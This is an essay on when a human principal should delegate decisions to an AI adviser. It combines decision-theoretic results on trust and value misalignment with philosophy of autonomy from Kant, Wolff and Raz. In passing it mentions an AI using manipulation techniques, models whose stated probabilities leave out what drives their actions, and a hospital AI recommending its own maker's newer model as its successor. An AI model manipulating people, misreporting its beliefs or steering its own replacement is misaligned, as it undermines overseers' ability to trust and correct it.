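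Philosophers call an expert like X modest. Modesty is not a defect, since an excellent cardiologist may doubt that she is the best in town, and her patients can still sensibly defer to her. One repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. This removes the contradiction, but *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the repaired rule also allows deference to some terrible experts. Suppose an AI gives a 20% probability that A is better whenever A is better, and an 80% probability whenever B is better. If the AI learned that its probability was 20%, it could infer that A was better, and so could the director. She therefore satisfies the repaired rule, although this AI would pick the wrong protocol every time.

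### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from choices instead. On their account, the director defers to the AI if she would give it power of attorney. This means that, for any decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the AI's probabilities determine the choice as by choosing herself. This assumes, for now, that the AI has exactly the same goals as she does.

They then looked for a condition on her beliefs that would guarantee this, and found one that they call total trust. It concerns her expectation of a quantity, which is the average of its possible values weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she totally trusts the AI, then whenever she learns that the AI expects a quantity to be at least *t*, she expects it to be at least *t* as well. If *E* is her expectation and *F* is the AI's, then for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

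*E*(*X* | *F*(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*.

For example, if she learns that the AI expects B to prevent at least 20 deaths a year, she must also expect at least 20, but she may expect 25. Total trust therefore allows for modest experts. When she learns that the better system is at least 70% sure of something, she can become 100% sure of it without breaking the rule.

Dorst and colleagues proved that the director totally trusts the AI exactly when she would let it choose in every decision problem. The reasoning is easiest to follow with two options, A and B. Let *X* be how much better B would be than A. The AI picks B when it expects *X* to be at least zero. If she totally trusts the AI, learning that it expects this makes her expect it too, so she has no wish to overrule the choice. The same reasoning applies when the AI picks A. Problems with more options need a longer proof.

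Conversely, suppose total trust fails, so that when the director learns that the AI expects B to prevent at least 20 deaths, she expects it to prevent only 15. Now suppose the AI must choose between B and a programme that is certain to prevent just under 20. It picks B whenever it expects B to prevent at least 20, but in those cases the director expects B to prevent almost 5 fewer deaths than the programme would. She therefore expects to save more lives by always choosing the programme herself.

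The condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. Kevin Dorst had earlier conjectured that it would be enough for the principal (the person deciding whether to delegate) to become confident of any claim, or any conditional claim, when she learned that the expert was confident of it. A computer search found a counterexample with three possibilities, to which the principal gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. She passes Dorst's original test, but the expert would always accept a bet that pays 29 in the first case and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, and she expects to lose 0.26 on that bet.

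### A case where delegating pays and one where it does not

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of total trust that fits the hospital well. Either protocol A or protocol B is better, and the director gives each a probability of 0.5. Choosing the better one is worth 1 and choosing the worse one −1. The AI gives A a probability of 0.8 if A is better, and gives B a probability of 0.9 if B is better.

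| | If A is better | If B is better |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's probability that A is better** | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Value the AI expects from A** | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| **Value the AI expects from B** | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| **AI's choice** | A | B |
| **Result** | 1 | 1 |

If the director chooses alone, either protocol has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If she delegates, her expected value is 1, because she gets 1 whichever protocol is better. But she does not satisfy the reflection principle. The AI gives A a probability of 0.8 only when A is better, so if she learned that the AI had done so, she should become certain that A is better rather than adopt 0.8 herself.

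With a small change to the AI, the director does worse by letting it choose. Suppose that it gives A a probability of 0.8 when A is better and 0.6 when B is better. A supplier offers the hospital a contract for equipment that only A uses. The contract is worth 0.45 if A is the better protocol and −0.55 if B is. Using the AI's probabilities, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.55, or 0.25, when A is better, and 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55, or 0.05, when B is better. The AI therefore signs in both cases. The director, who gives A a probability of 0.5, expects 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.55, or −0.05, from signing, and she could have had 0 by declining.

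Total trust fails here because the AI leans towards A whatever the truth is. Its probability for A is always at least 0.6, so learning that it is at least 0.6 gives the director no information, and her own probability for A stays at 0.5.

This AI can still be useful. If the director could see its probability before deciding, she would know that 0.8 meant A and 0.6 meant B. She would sign only in the first case and expect to gain 0.5 × 0.45, or about 0.23. Delegating would also work well for a contract worth 0.3 if A is better and −0.7 if it is not. The AI would then sign only when A is better, and she would expect to gain 0.15. So whether she should delegate to this AI depends on which contract she expects the supplier to offer.

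Dorst and colleagues also found a way to check for total trust using the opinions the AI might have. When there are only two possibilities, the check has two conditions. First, the director's own probability must lie between the probabilities the AI might have. Her 50% meets this condition if those are 10% and 80%, but not if they are 60% and 80%. Second, each of the AI's possible probabilities must lie between the one it would move to on learning its own opinion and the others it might have had. The AI that is always wrong fails the second condition. When A is better, it gives A 20%, which is not between the 100% it would move to on learning its own opinion and its other possible probability, 80%.

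### Why accuracy on average is not enough

Delegating to an AI whose probabilities are more accurate than her own can still leave the director worse off, depending on how one measures accuracy. In the contract example, she loses by letting the AI that leans towards A sign, even though it is more accurate by a common measure, the Brier score. This is the squared distance between a probability and the truth, so lower is better. The AI scores 0.04 when A is better and 0.36 when B is better, an average of 0.20, while the director, who always says 0.5, scores 0.25.

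Dorst and colleagues prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the AI's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on *every* reasonable measure. A measure counts as reasonable if anyone should expect to score best by reporting her real estimate. Many measures qualify, including some that depend almost entirely on whether an estimate falls on the right side of a particular threshold. They admit that the equivalence would fail if, as some philosophers hold, the Brier score were the only correct measure.

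*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a simpler proof using a kind of measure, due to Jason Konek, that shows why accuracy and good choices go together. A person makes an error if she would accept a gamble that in fact loses money or reject one that wins, and the size of the error is the amount lost or missed. Her inaccuracy is the weighted total of these errors across all the gambles she might be offered. Different weightings give different measures, and total trust requires the AI to do at least as well as the director on every measure of this kind.

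This suggests a less demanding standard. If the director knows roughly which decisions the hospital will face, she can weight them by how likely they are and ignore the rest. The AI's leaning towards A does no harm if nobody offers a contract on which it matters.

### Trusting an adviser on one subject

Most advisers deserve deference on only some subjects. The director might let the AI choose between antibiotics but not between candidates for head nurse. A local version of total trust covers only quantities that depend on the answer to a particular question. The reasoning given earlier also applies to this version when there are two options. Dorst and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the local version is also equivalent to delegation when there are more than two options, but they did not prove it.

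*Local Trust* illustrates the local version with a weather forecaster called Alice, who gives only four forecasts.

| Alice's forecast of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1 day in 15 | always |
| **75%** | 1 day in 3 | 70% of the time |
| **25%** | 2 days in 5 | 25% of the time |
| **0%** | 1 day in 5 | never |

Without a forecast, the chance of rain is 40%. A farmer who learns that Alice's forecast is at least 75% should put the chance at 75%, as total trust requires. But if he learns that her forecast is exactly 75%, he should put the chance at 70%, because she is a little overconfident when she forecasts 75%. He totally trusts her about rain without matching her probabilities, even if she has no doubts about her own expertise.

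The difference can cost him. Suppose the farmer can take a bet that pays 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it does not, which is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. On his own he would decline and get 0. If Alice decides for him, she accepts whenever she forecasts 100% or 75%. The 100% days add 28/15, or about 1.87, to his expected payoff and the 75% days subtract about 0.67, leaving 1.2. If he hears her forecast and then decides, he accepts only on the 100% days and expects 1.87.

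So the farmer does better by letting Alice decide than by ignoring her, and better still by hearing her forecast and correcting it. If he let her forecast replace all his own reasons, including what he knows of her overconfidence, he would lose the 0.67 that the correction adds. But the correction depends on her record. He would need several hundred days on which she forecast 75% to tell with any confidence that the true frequency was 70% instead, and the director will rarely have that many comparable decisions.

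### When the adviser wants something else

So far the AI has had the same aims as the director. But people often delegate to others whose aims differ slightly from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges more than his clients would like. Herrmann and colleagues ask how much difference in aims a principal can tolerate.

Their main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the director to prefer letting the AI decide every problem. It assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, which excludes modest advisers, and that the possible options are varied enough to be combined freely. The condition is that if she learned exactly what the AI believes and values, whatever that turned out to be, the AI would strictly prefer one option to another whenever she then did. It follows that if she prefers to delegate everything and learns that the AI considers one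 event more likely than another, she must then consider it at least as likely.

The proof constructs a choice around any possible disagreement. If the AI might have beliefs and values that would lead it to pick the option she considers worse, one can set up a choice in which the two options differ only if the AI has those beliefs and values, so delegating that choice can only hurt her.

The earlier hospital example is less artificial. B prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients but causes 60 more cases of lasting kidney damage. Suppose the director regards a death as five times as bad as a case of kidney damage, while the AI acts as if it were only twice as bad. For the director, the deaths prevented are equivalent to 100 cases of kidney damage, which outweighs the 60 that B causes, so she wants B. The AI counts those deaths as only 40 cases, so it picks A, and would do so even with perfect forecasts.

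Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment of values. They are right, but the standard is so strict partly because it counts any loss, however small, as a failure. If the AI's ratio were 4.9 instead of 5, the two would still disagree about a protocol that prevented 20 deaths and caused 99 cases of kidney damage. The director would favour it by 1 unit and the AI would oppose it by 1. She would have little reason to refuse a very well-informed AI over such a small and rare loss.

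The standard is much easier to meet for a single kind of problem. If two protocols differ only in how many patients die, the director can delegate that choice based on the AI's forecasts, however the AI weighs deaths against kidney damage. Disagreement about beliefs can also be harmless. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely will face a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and loses *x* if it doesn't. The agent's probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and the principal is sure that it will rain if the agent's probability is 0.6 and stay dry if it is 0.4.

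If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent accepts exactly when it is going to rain, which is ideal. She always accepts if *x* is lower and always declines if *x* is higher, as she would have on her own. She therefore never does worse by delegating. But if *x* is 0.9 and the agent's probability is 0.6, she turns down a bet that she would have known was a winner if she had learned its probability.

A difference in values can also cancel out the benefit of better information. In another of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she always opens it, she expects 2. Bob sees one of the two numbers that are not in the box before he decides. If he wanted what Alice wants, he would leave the box shut whenever he saw the 8, and she would expect about 2.33 by delegating. But opening the box is also worth an extra 4 or −3 to Bob, with equal probability.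 He therefore sometimes opens it when Alice would want it shut, or leaves it shut when she would want it open. This lowers her expectation from delegating to about 1.92, so she should open the box herself.

### Reach and stakes

An agent may also face different problems from the person who delegates to it. Herrmann and colleagues call the options and problems that an agent brings with it its reach. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice will face one of three boxes at random. Opening the first is worth 2 on average, opening the second is worth 0, and the third is best left shut, so she expects about 0.67. Bob will face one of five boxes, Alice's three and two others worth 2.5 and 5, so he expects 1.9. Alice should let him act for her even if he keeps 1 for himself each time, because she would still expect 0.9.

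Similarly, the director's AI might design a protocol C that no clinician had thought of. If the worst protocol an AI could design were better than both A and B, she should delegate even to an AI that aimed for the worst result. But this reach can also make things much worse. Herrmann and colleagues mention that an AI may have sophisticated manipulation techniques and may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that a human never would. An AI that can only pick between A and B can do no more harm than the worse of the two, but an AI that can also change doses and reorder drugs can do much more.

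A small chance of a very bad result can outweigh a reliable benefit. Suppose that delegating gains 1 if all goes well, but with probability *q* it loses 100. The director should delegate only if

(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 100 > 0,

which means that *q* must be below 1/101, or about 1%. If the possible loss is 10,000, *q* must be below about 0.01%.

It is hard to establish these things by watching the AI at work. Even if *q* were 1%, the director would have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 decisions in a row without a disaster. So she would need roughly 300 disaster-free decisions to be reasonably confident that *q* was below 1%, and about 30,000 to be as confident that it was below 0.01%. Those decisions would also have to resemble the ones she cared about.

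Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chose between acting and delegating and learned from the results. A standard learning algorithm reliably settled on the better policy only when the payoffs did not vary much. A loss of 100 once in several hundred decisions makes the payoffs vary a lot, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise.

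Reducing the possible loss is often easier than proving that it is unlikely. If the hospital lets the AI choose between A and B but not change any doses, the worst loss might fall from 100 to 10 while the gain stays at 1, and the director could then tolerate a *q* of up to 9%. Using the AI on fewer patients reduces the gain along with the loss, so it helps only if the hospital would notice the harm in time to stop.

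### Ideal reasoners and real ones

All these results assume that the principal and the agent have consistent probabilities and always choose the option with the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues say that this assumption rarely holds in practice, particularly for AI systems. They defend it as a standard to aim at, and add that if delegating everything to an ideal agent is hard to justify, it will be harder to justify with an opaque one.

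Some recent models come fairly close to satisfying the assumption, at least on simple problems. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who was the werewolf in a party game, and how social science experiments would turn out. They asked 16 questions about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision, often with stated payoffs. They tried to predict a model's answers to some questions by inferring a single degree of belief from its answers to the others. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

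A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so these results are evidence about whether the theorems apply to it, but not about whether anyone should delegate to it.

The theorems also take the director's opinion of the AI as given. The expectation *E* in the definition of total trust is hers, so if a salesman has convinced her that a worthless system is never wrong, she may totally trust it and therefore expect to do better by letting it choose. The theorem shows only that her preference fits her beliefs. To have good reason for those beliefs, she needs to know how often the AI has been right at each level of confidence.

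### Taking the probabilities and keeping the choice

The theorem of Dorst and colleagues combines the AI's probabilities with the director's own values. Letting the AI choose is equivalent only if it shares those values. Suppose B is certain to cause the 60 cases of kidney damage but will prevent the 20 deaths only if it works as hoped, which the AI considers 90% likely. By the director's weights, B is worth 0.9 × 100 − 60 = 30. By the AI's weights, it is worth 0.9 × 40 − 60 = −24, so the AI recommends A. The director would therefore get A if she followed the recommendation, but would pick B if she applied her own weights to the AI's probability.

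*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. The evidence may support a probability but leave the choice open because nobody has said how much the outcomes matter. The paper's method trains a model to report its belief in such cases without choosing an action, and to apply the user's values when the user supplies them.

This depends on the model reporting its probabilities fully. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis. In separate sessions, they asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and what they would do about it. A model's decision helped to predict the diagnosis even when its stated probability was already known, so the probability left out some of what the model had worked out. A director who took only the probabilities would have lost that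 information, though the loss was small for the strongest models.

Letting the model reason first may help. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that reasoning brought models' actions closer to their decoded beliefs in all three sets of problems tested. In one set, the measured gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

The director could instead tell the AI how she weighs deaths against kidney damage and let it choose. Smolin and Wilder tested such instructions, including one to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, which means acting whenever the probability is above one in three. They could predict the most capable models' choices well from the models' inferred beliefs and the threshold the instruction implied. But under either arrangement the director can weigh only the outcomes she knows about, so how she weighs kidney damage will make no difference if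 the AI's report leaves it out.

The theorems here compare only the results the director can expect, so they don't settle whose decision it is. In the first example, her expected result is 1 whether the AI assigns the protocol itself, she signs its recommendation unread, or she spends a week thinking about it before signing. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, by contrast, built a model of delegation that separates the right to decide from actual control.

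## The argument that deferring is not deciding

Even if the director has excellent grounds for expecting B to save lives, there is a simple argument that she does not decide on B when she signs the order for it:

1. To decide what to do is to settle it on one's own assessment of the reasons.
2. Someone who defers to uncheckable advice makes no such assessment.
3. So someone who defers to uncheckable advice does not decide.

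If the first two claims are true, the third is too, however good the adviser is. It would apply to someone who defers to an AI that has never made a mistake and to a patient who follows an excellent cardiologist's advice, but not to a director whom the AI had persuaded with an argument she could follow.

The argument doesn't show that the AI decided, since deciding also requires being accountable for the choice, and the board cannot hold an AI accountable. If neither the director nor the AI decided, the hospital changed how it treats its patients without anyone deciding that it should. This does sometimes happen in organisations, but it is odd enough to justify a close look at the argument's first two steps.

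### Kant's complaint

In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant blames laziness and cowardice for keeping so many adults immature, by which he means unable to use their own understanding without someone else's guidance. If he has a book that thinks for him, a pastor who acts as his conscience and a physician who prescribes his diet, he writes, he has "no need to think" as long as he can pay.

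*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Kant, takes this remark fairly literally. Someone who relies on an expert in this way ends up with beliefs but is not strictly thinking, because she does not see the reasons for them, just as a toddler in a baby walker is not strictly walking. This is close to the second step of the argument.

Kant's considered view was narrower than his examples suggest. He thought that testimony could give people knowledge, for instance when letters report that a great man has died and the local authorities then announce his burial. The chapter follows Axel Gelfert's suggestion that Kant objected to relying on testimony only for questions that reason alone can settle, including moral ones. Whether B leads to fewer deaths is not such a question, so the physician is a poor example. The chapter calls it too drastic to imply, as Kant does, that such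 reliance is always wrong.

The pastor is a better example. Kant held that everyone must answer for his own conduct in moral matters, and that a pastor cannot take over that responsibility. Kant's complaint therefore applies to the director if she lets the AI judge how many cases of kidney damage are as bad as a death, but it hardly applies if she only accepts its forecast.

Kant didn't want people to follow their own judgement in every role. He thought an officer on duty must obey an order without disputing it, but may criticise it in print when he is off duty.

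### Wolff's doctor and his sinking ship

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (1970) states the first step of the argument most plainly. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, he holds that people have a duty to take responsibility for their actions, which means trying to find out what they ought to do. They must gain knowledge, predict outcomes, reflect on their motives and criticise their principles. An autonomous person may listen to advice, but he makes it his own by judging whether it is good. He learns about his obligations as a mathematician learns from a colleague's proof, by following an argument he did not think of himself, rather than by accepting reports of things he cannot see, as people do when they learn from an explorer.

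Wolff's main target is the state. He argues that to obey a law is to do what it requires because the law requires it, and that an autonomous person never does something just because he is ordered to. He concludes that no state seems to have a right to obedience. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 7 Wolff, “The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy”*, a set of notes for a 2012 course, examines the argument premise by premise and questions whether he can treat advice differently from commands. Advisers cannot always show people their reasons, and a reliable person's recommendation sometimes seems to be a reason in itself.

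Wolff accepts that when he commits himself to whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, he gives up his autonomy about his health. He thinks this is reasonable, and wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable not to do so. So even if Wolff would say that the director had not decided, he need not think she had done anything foolish. He would also still hold her responsible for B, because a person who gives up his autonomy remains responsible for what he does.

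Another of Wolff's examples makes it less clear that she failed to decide. A passenger on a sinking ship sees everyone obeying the captain and does what the captain says, because disobedience would cause dangerous confusion. According to Wolff, this passenger is not really obeying, because the order is just one of the facts he takes into account, and he would do the same if the others had started following another passenger. But the director can also treat the recommendation of B, by an AI with a good record, as one of the facts she takes into account when she chooses. If the passenger makes his own decision, the director seems to make hers too.

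Wolff's patient seems to differ from the passenger in having committed himself in advance to whatever the doctor prescribes. The passenger considers each order as it comes, and would presumably ignore one to jump into the propellers. The patient may know nothing about medicine, and the passenger may know nothing about ships. This suggests that whether someone is deciding when she follows advice she cannot check depends on what sort of commitment she has made to the adviser.

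### Four people who defer

The replies to the argument are easier to judge if one applies them to particular people.

A patient who needs a new hip finds out how many hip operations each of three local surgeons did last year and how many of their patients needed a second operation. She asks her family doctor about the surgeons and picks one. The surgeon then chooses the implant and the technique, neither of which she could have judged.

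A director at another hospital receives about forty AI recommendations a week and approves them all without opening them. He has never asked how often the system is right.

A man of 25 finds an adviser with an excellent record and resolves to do whatever this adviser tells him for the rest of his life.

The managers of a third hospital need to replace their AI system because its contract is running out. They ask the system what to buy. It recommends a newer model from the same company, and they buy that model only because the system recommended it.

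If deciding requires assessing the case for an option oneself, then none of these people decides to do what the adviser recommends. Yet the patient seems quite different from the director who opens nothing, and a good account of deciding should explain why.

### Committing oneself and answering for it

One could resist the argument by denying that deciding requires any assessment of reasons. A shopper who takes one of two identical tins of soup has no reason to prefer it, but he has settled which one to buy. People also decide things on a whim. On this view, a person decides by committing herself to an option and answering for it, however little she understands about it.

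People who defer do have to answer for what they do. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, which draws on an essay by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, argues that deferring to an authority cannot undermine anyone's responsibility for what she does or believes. If so, the director cannot excuse herself by saying that the AI chose B. Some people may defer partly because they hope to have such an excuse. Kant accused people of submitting to the formulas of holy men so that they could blame someone else when they acted wrongly.

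People can also stop feeling responsible while still being responsible. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who considered the loss of this feeling the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority.

But someone can be responsible for something she never decided. A nurse who falls asleep on duty is responsible for missing an alarm, although she did not decide to ignore it. The reply therefore also requires a commitment, which the nurse never made.

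Even with that addition, the reply implies that all four people are deciding. The patient signs a consent form, the director who opens nothing signs forty orders a week, the managers sign a contract, and the man of 25 does what his adviser tells him and must answer for it. That result is sensible for working out whom to blame, but it doesn't help to establish who settled what to do. If the system had sent that director forty different recommendations, he would have signed those instead, so his signature had no influence on which treatments his patients got.

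The shopper did have such an influence, because only his own arbitrary choice determined which tin he took. If he had tossed a coin, he might have said that he let the coin decide, even though a coin cannot assess anything. People can settle a question without assessing any reasons, so the first step of the argument is too strong as it stands. But the person must still be connected to the option by more than a signature.

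### Judging the adviser

A more promising reply is that a serious decision does require an assessment of reasons, but people who defer sometimes make one. The patient assessed the surgeons rather than the implant, and she had reasons for her higher-order judgement about whom to trust, on what and until when.

*Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson 2022) quotes a definition by Sandy Goldberg that can be used to test this reply. Goldberg defines an epistemically autonomous person as one who judges and decides on the basis of reasons she possesses, appreciates their significance, and could explain, if asked, how they bear on her decision.

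The director does not have the AI's reasons for recommending B. But suppose the AI picked the better treatment in 36 of 40 clinical trials before anyone knew the results. That record gives her a reason to choose B. She understands how strong the reason is, and she can explain to the board why it favours B. Her decision fits Goldberg's definition, which does not require her reasons to be about the protocols themselves.

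Matheson would say that she merely defers on the first-order question of which protocol is better. But he allows that people can think for themselves about the higher-order question of whom to trust. He also points out that autonomy does not require independence, and borrows the phrase "thinking for ourselves, not by ourselves" from a philosopher named King.

Raz uses a similar idea against Wolff. In a passage that Kirby quotes in *The Service Conception* (2017), Raz argues that a person who follows an authority keeps her "ultimate self-reliance", because she relies on her own judgement when she recognises the authority, just as she does when she keeps a promise or uses a technical device. He thinks autonomous people sometimes use their autonomy wisely by seeing that they would do better to follow someone else, even though the authority's ruling then replaces some of their own reasons. So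 he thinks the anarchist is wrong to assume that autonomous people decide every issue on its merits.

According to *Kant on Enlightenment*, Kant similarly allowed in his lectures that following a formula can help the understanding if one has first thought the formula through. "Trust this system to forecast deaths" could be such a formula.

A sceptic could answer that choosing an adviser is different from choosing B. Matheson imagines an amateur who wants a fancy dessert and could have Martha Stewart, the American cookery writer, make it. He uses the example to ask why anyone should think for themselves when experts are available, but it also seems to support the sceptic. An amateur who lets Stewart make the dessert has chosen a good baker but hasn't baked anything. Perhaps the director has likewise chosen a good adviser without deciding on a protocol.

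But deciding isn't much like baking. A traveller may resolve to take the cheapest train on Friday and learn from the timetable that this is the 6:15. He has decided to take the 6:15, and nobody would say the timetable decided for him. He chose the criterion and used the timetable to find the train that met it. The director is in much the same position if she wants the protocol with fewer deaths and uses the AI to find out which one that is. She has left much of the finding out to the AI, but Wolff's autonomous person would also have to rely on others to predict the outcomes of anything complicated.

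The traveller would have decided less if he had asked for "the best train" and accepted an answer based on a formula he had never seen for weighing price against speed. The director likewise decides less if she leaves the AI to weigh deaths against kidney damage.

Raz also recognises that people sometimes have good reason to decide for themselves even when someone else would decide better. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who does not care about water toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board. But if choosing for herself were an important exercise of her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on that question, even if it would choose better.

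Most patients are probably happy to let the surgeon choose the implant, but a patient might prefer to decide for herself whether to have the operation at all. She might prefer this even if the surgeon's predictions of whether she would be glad of it were right 85% of the time and her own only 75%. Placani doubts that people can always weigh the value of being right against the value of choosing for oneself, because there may be no common scale for the two. The director hardly faces this difficulty, because other people will receive the treatment, and whatever she gains by choosing it personally is very small compared with the deaths that a worse choice would cause.

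Gur argues that even if Raz is right, authority and autonomy still conflict, because one aspect of autonomy gives way to another. That seems a fair description of the director, who gives up judging between the protocols but still has to judge the AI. But the fact that she loses something by deferring does not show that she has stopped deciding.

On this reply, the patient differs from the director who opens nothing, because he has made no judgement about his system. The reply also explains why the managers were wrong to let the AI choose its own successor. They had no reason to think it was good at choosing software, and its maker stood to gain from the answer. If the patient had let her family doctor choose the surgeon, she could still have had good reasons of her own, since family doctors see how their patients recover and usually gain nothing by recommending one surgeon over another.

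The hard case is the man who resolved at 25 to obey his adviser on everything for life. He did judge whom to trust, on what and until when. If any well-founded judgement about an adviser is enough to make deferring one's own decision, then whatever he does at 60 on this adviser's orders is his own decision, even if the adviser has become senile. That is hard to believe, so the judgement must also have to meet some further condition.

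### Deciding more or less

Whether deferring is still deciding may not have a yes-or-no answer. Wolff says that people can give up their autonomy on one question or one kind of question, for a limited period or for life, with exceptions such as refusing to kill. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) similarly argue in *Autonomy by Design* that someone can lose autonomy in one field and keep it in others. A programmer who can no longer write code without an AI assistant has lost some autonomy, but this may not matter much if he writes better programs with the assistant than he did alone.

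Choosing a protocol involves settling smaller questions, such as which outcomes matter and how much, which protocols to consider, which of them does best, and when to review the choice. The director may have settled all of these except which protocol does best, unlike the director who opens nothing, who has settled none of them.

She could also be more or less involved in answering any one of them. Popowicz (2019), in *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility*, points out that authorities can be collaborators and guides as well as sources of knowledge. A director who asks the AI to describe three protocols and the main risks of each, and then picks one, does more of the deciding than one who asks only which protocol to adopt.

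The view that deciding comes in degrees naturally describes the man who resolved to obey, who decided a great deal at 25 and decides very little at 60. The view is probably right, but it does not explain what makes someone decide more. We cannot measure this by counting the questions a person settles, because the director would not decide appreciably more by also choosing the colour of the consent forms. Responsibility does not shrink in proportion to the number of questions deferred either, since a person who leaves nine questions out of ten to an adviser does not thereby escape nine-tenths of the blame.

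### What a judgement about an adviser needs

The patient's trust in her surgeon has three features that are partly or wholly missing in the other cases.

| | **Grounds for the trust** | **Limits on it** | **Ability to withdraw it** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient** | The surgeons' results and her doctor's opinion | One hip operation | Until the anaesthetic |
| **Director who opens nothing** | None | None | Yes, but he would not notice a reason to |
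| **Man who resolved to obey** | Good ones, at 25 | None | None, if he keeps his resolution |
| **Managers who let the AI choose its successor** | Only the old system's recommendation | Those in the new contract | When the contract allows |

If the director's trust in the AI has all three, the second step of the argument is false of her, because she has assessed reasons that bear on what to do and her assessment helps explain why her patients get B. The second step is true of the director who opens nothing.

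The grounds need not be elaborate if little depends on them. Matheson describes Stan, who hears on a sports programme that Wayne Gretzky would be the leading points scorer in North American ice hockey even without his 894 goals. It would be silly for Stan to check this by collecting the results of every match. The director has far more reason to investigate. Raz likewise holds that the inquiry into an authority should match the importance of the matter. In his view, people with no reliable way to recognise an authority can follow it only haphazardly.

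Kirby shows that Raz does not keep to this requirement, since Raz elsewhere defends the authority of governments over citizens who could never be brought to accept it. Kirby argues that Raz must choose between the requirement and this defence, because following an authority preserves people's self-reliance only if they have reliable beliefs about whether it deserves to be followed. This seems right. If the director's AI is excellent but she has no reason to think so, her patients may do very well, but she is not relying on her own judgement in any useful sense.

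In some fields, an outsider may be unable to get good grounds for trusting an adviser. Matheson discusses what the philosopher Nguyen calls "cognitive islands", where only an expert can tell who the experts are. A person who has to follow advice in such a field can still commit to following it and take responsibility for the result, but she cannot claim to have judged her adviser.

The director has to know what each recommendation is about to keep to the limits of her trust, which is a good reason to read even recommendations one cannot assess. The director who signs them unread would learn little about their merits by reading them, but he would notice if one proposed closing the children's ward.

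She also needs to know when the system is likely to fail on the usual kind of question. Buijsman and colleagues argue that using a tool competently also requires deciding when to rely on it and when to question it. A radiologist can see that a patient is no longer holding his breath and pause the scan before it produces a misleading image. Most AI systems give no such signals, so their users have to rely on general claims about accuracy.

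Buijsman and colleagues suggest building in warnings. NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted, can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet. If a second system pointed out prescriptions from vets, the doctor would know when to doubt the prediction. The director could similarly use a warning that her patients were on average fifteen years older than those in the system's training data. She could see that this was a reason for caution without understanding the analysis.

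The man who resolved to obey is unable to withdraw. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues discuss a similar case from Blöser and colleagues. Pat believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. He formed this belief freely, and it fits his other values. His son's children are flourishing although their parents are unmarried, but Pat is unable to reconsider. Niker and colleagues conclude that autonomy requires the ability to revise one's attitudes when new evidence calls them into question.

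An adviser who deserves obedience now may well stop deserving it. If there is a 2% chance each year that he will lose his judgement or his honesty, the chance that he still has both after 40 years is 0.98^40, or about 45%. That should worry someone who has bound himself to the adviser for life, but it matters much less to someone who can leave and would notice the change.

This doesn't mean that people must be able to withdraw at every moment. A patient cannot change her mind during two hours under anaesthetic, but we would not say that the operation is any less her decision. She would be very unlikely to learn anything about her surgeon in that time that would change her mind. The ability to withdraw matters most over periods in which people could learn that their adviser is worse than they thought and still act on it.

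People seldom choose their advisers as deliberately as the patient did. Niker and colleagues use the term pre-authorisation for giving certain people or institutions preferential access to one's decisions. Someone who has pre-authorised a friend may take in what the friend says without consciously evaluating it each time. Niker and colleagues suggest that the brain applies something like a sceptical filter to what people hear and loosens it for trusted sources, though they admit the evidence is modest.

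Niker and colleagues used short scenarios to test how people regard such influences. Participants thought an influence much less undue when it came from someone who shared their worldview than when the same influence came from someone who did not, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for familiarity. This is evidence about when people *feel* that a decision is their own. The researchers point out that people can be wrong about that, and that an untrustworthy source can manipulate them more easily when their filter is loosened.

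Pre-authorisation also tends to develop without anyone intending it. After two years of good recommendations, the director may have come to trust the system on questions she never considered when the hospital bought it. In that case, she never made the judgement about the adviser that would make the later decisions hers. She could make one by asking from time to time whether she would choose the system now, and for which questions.

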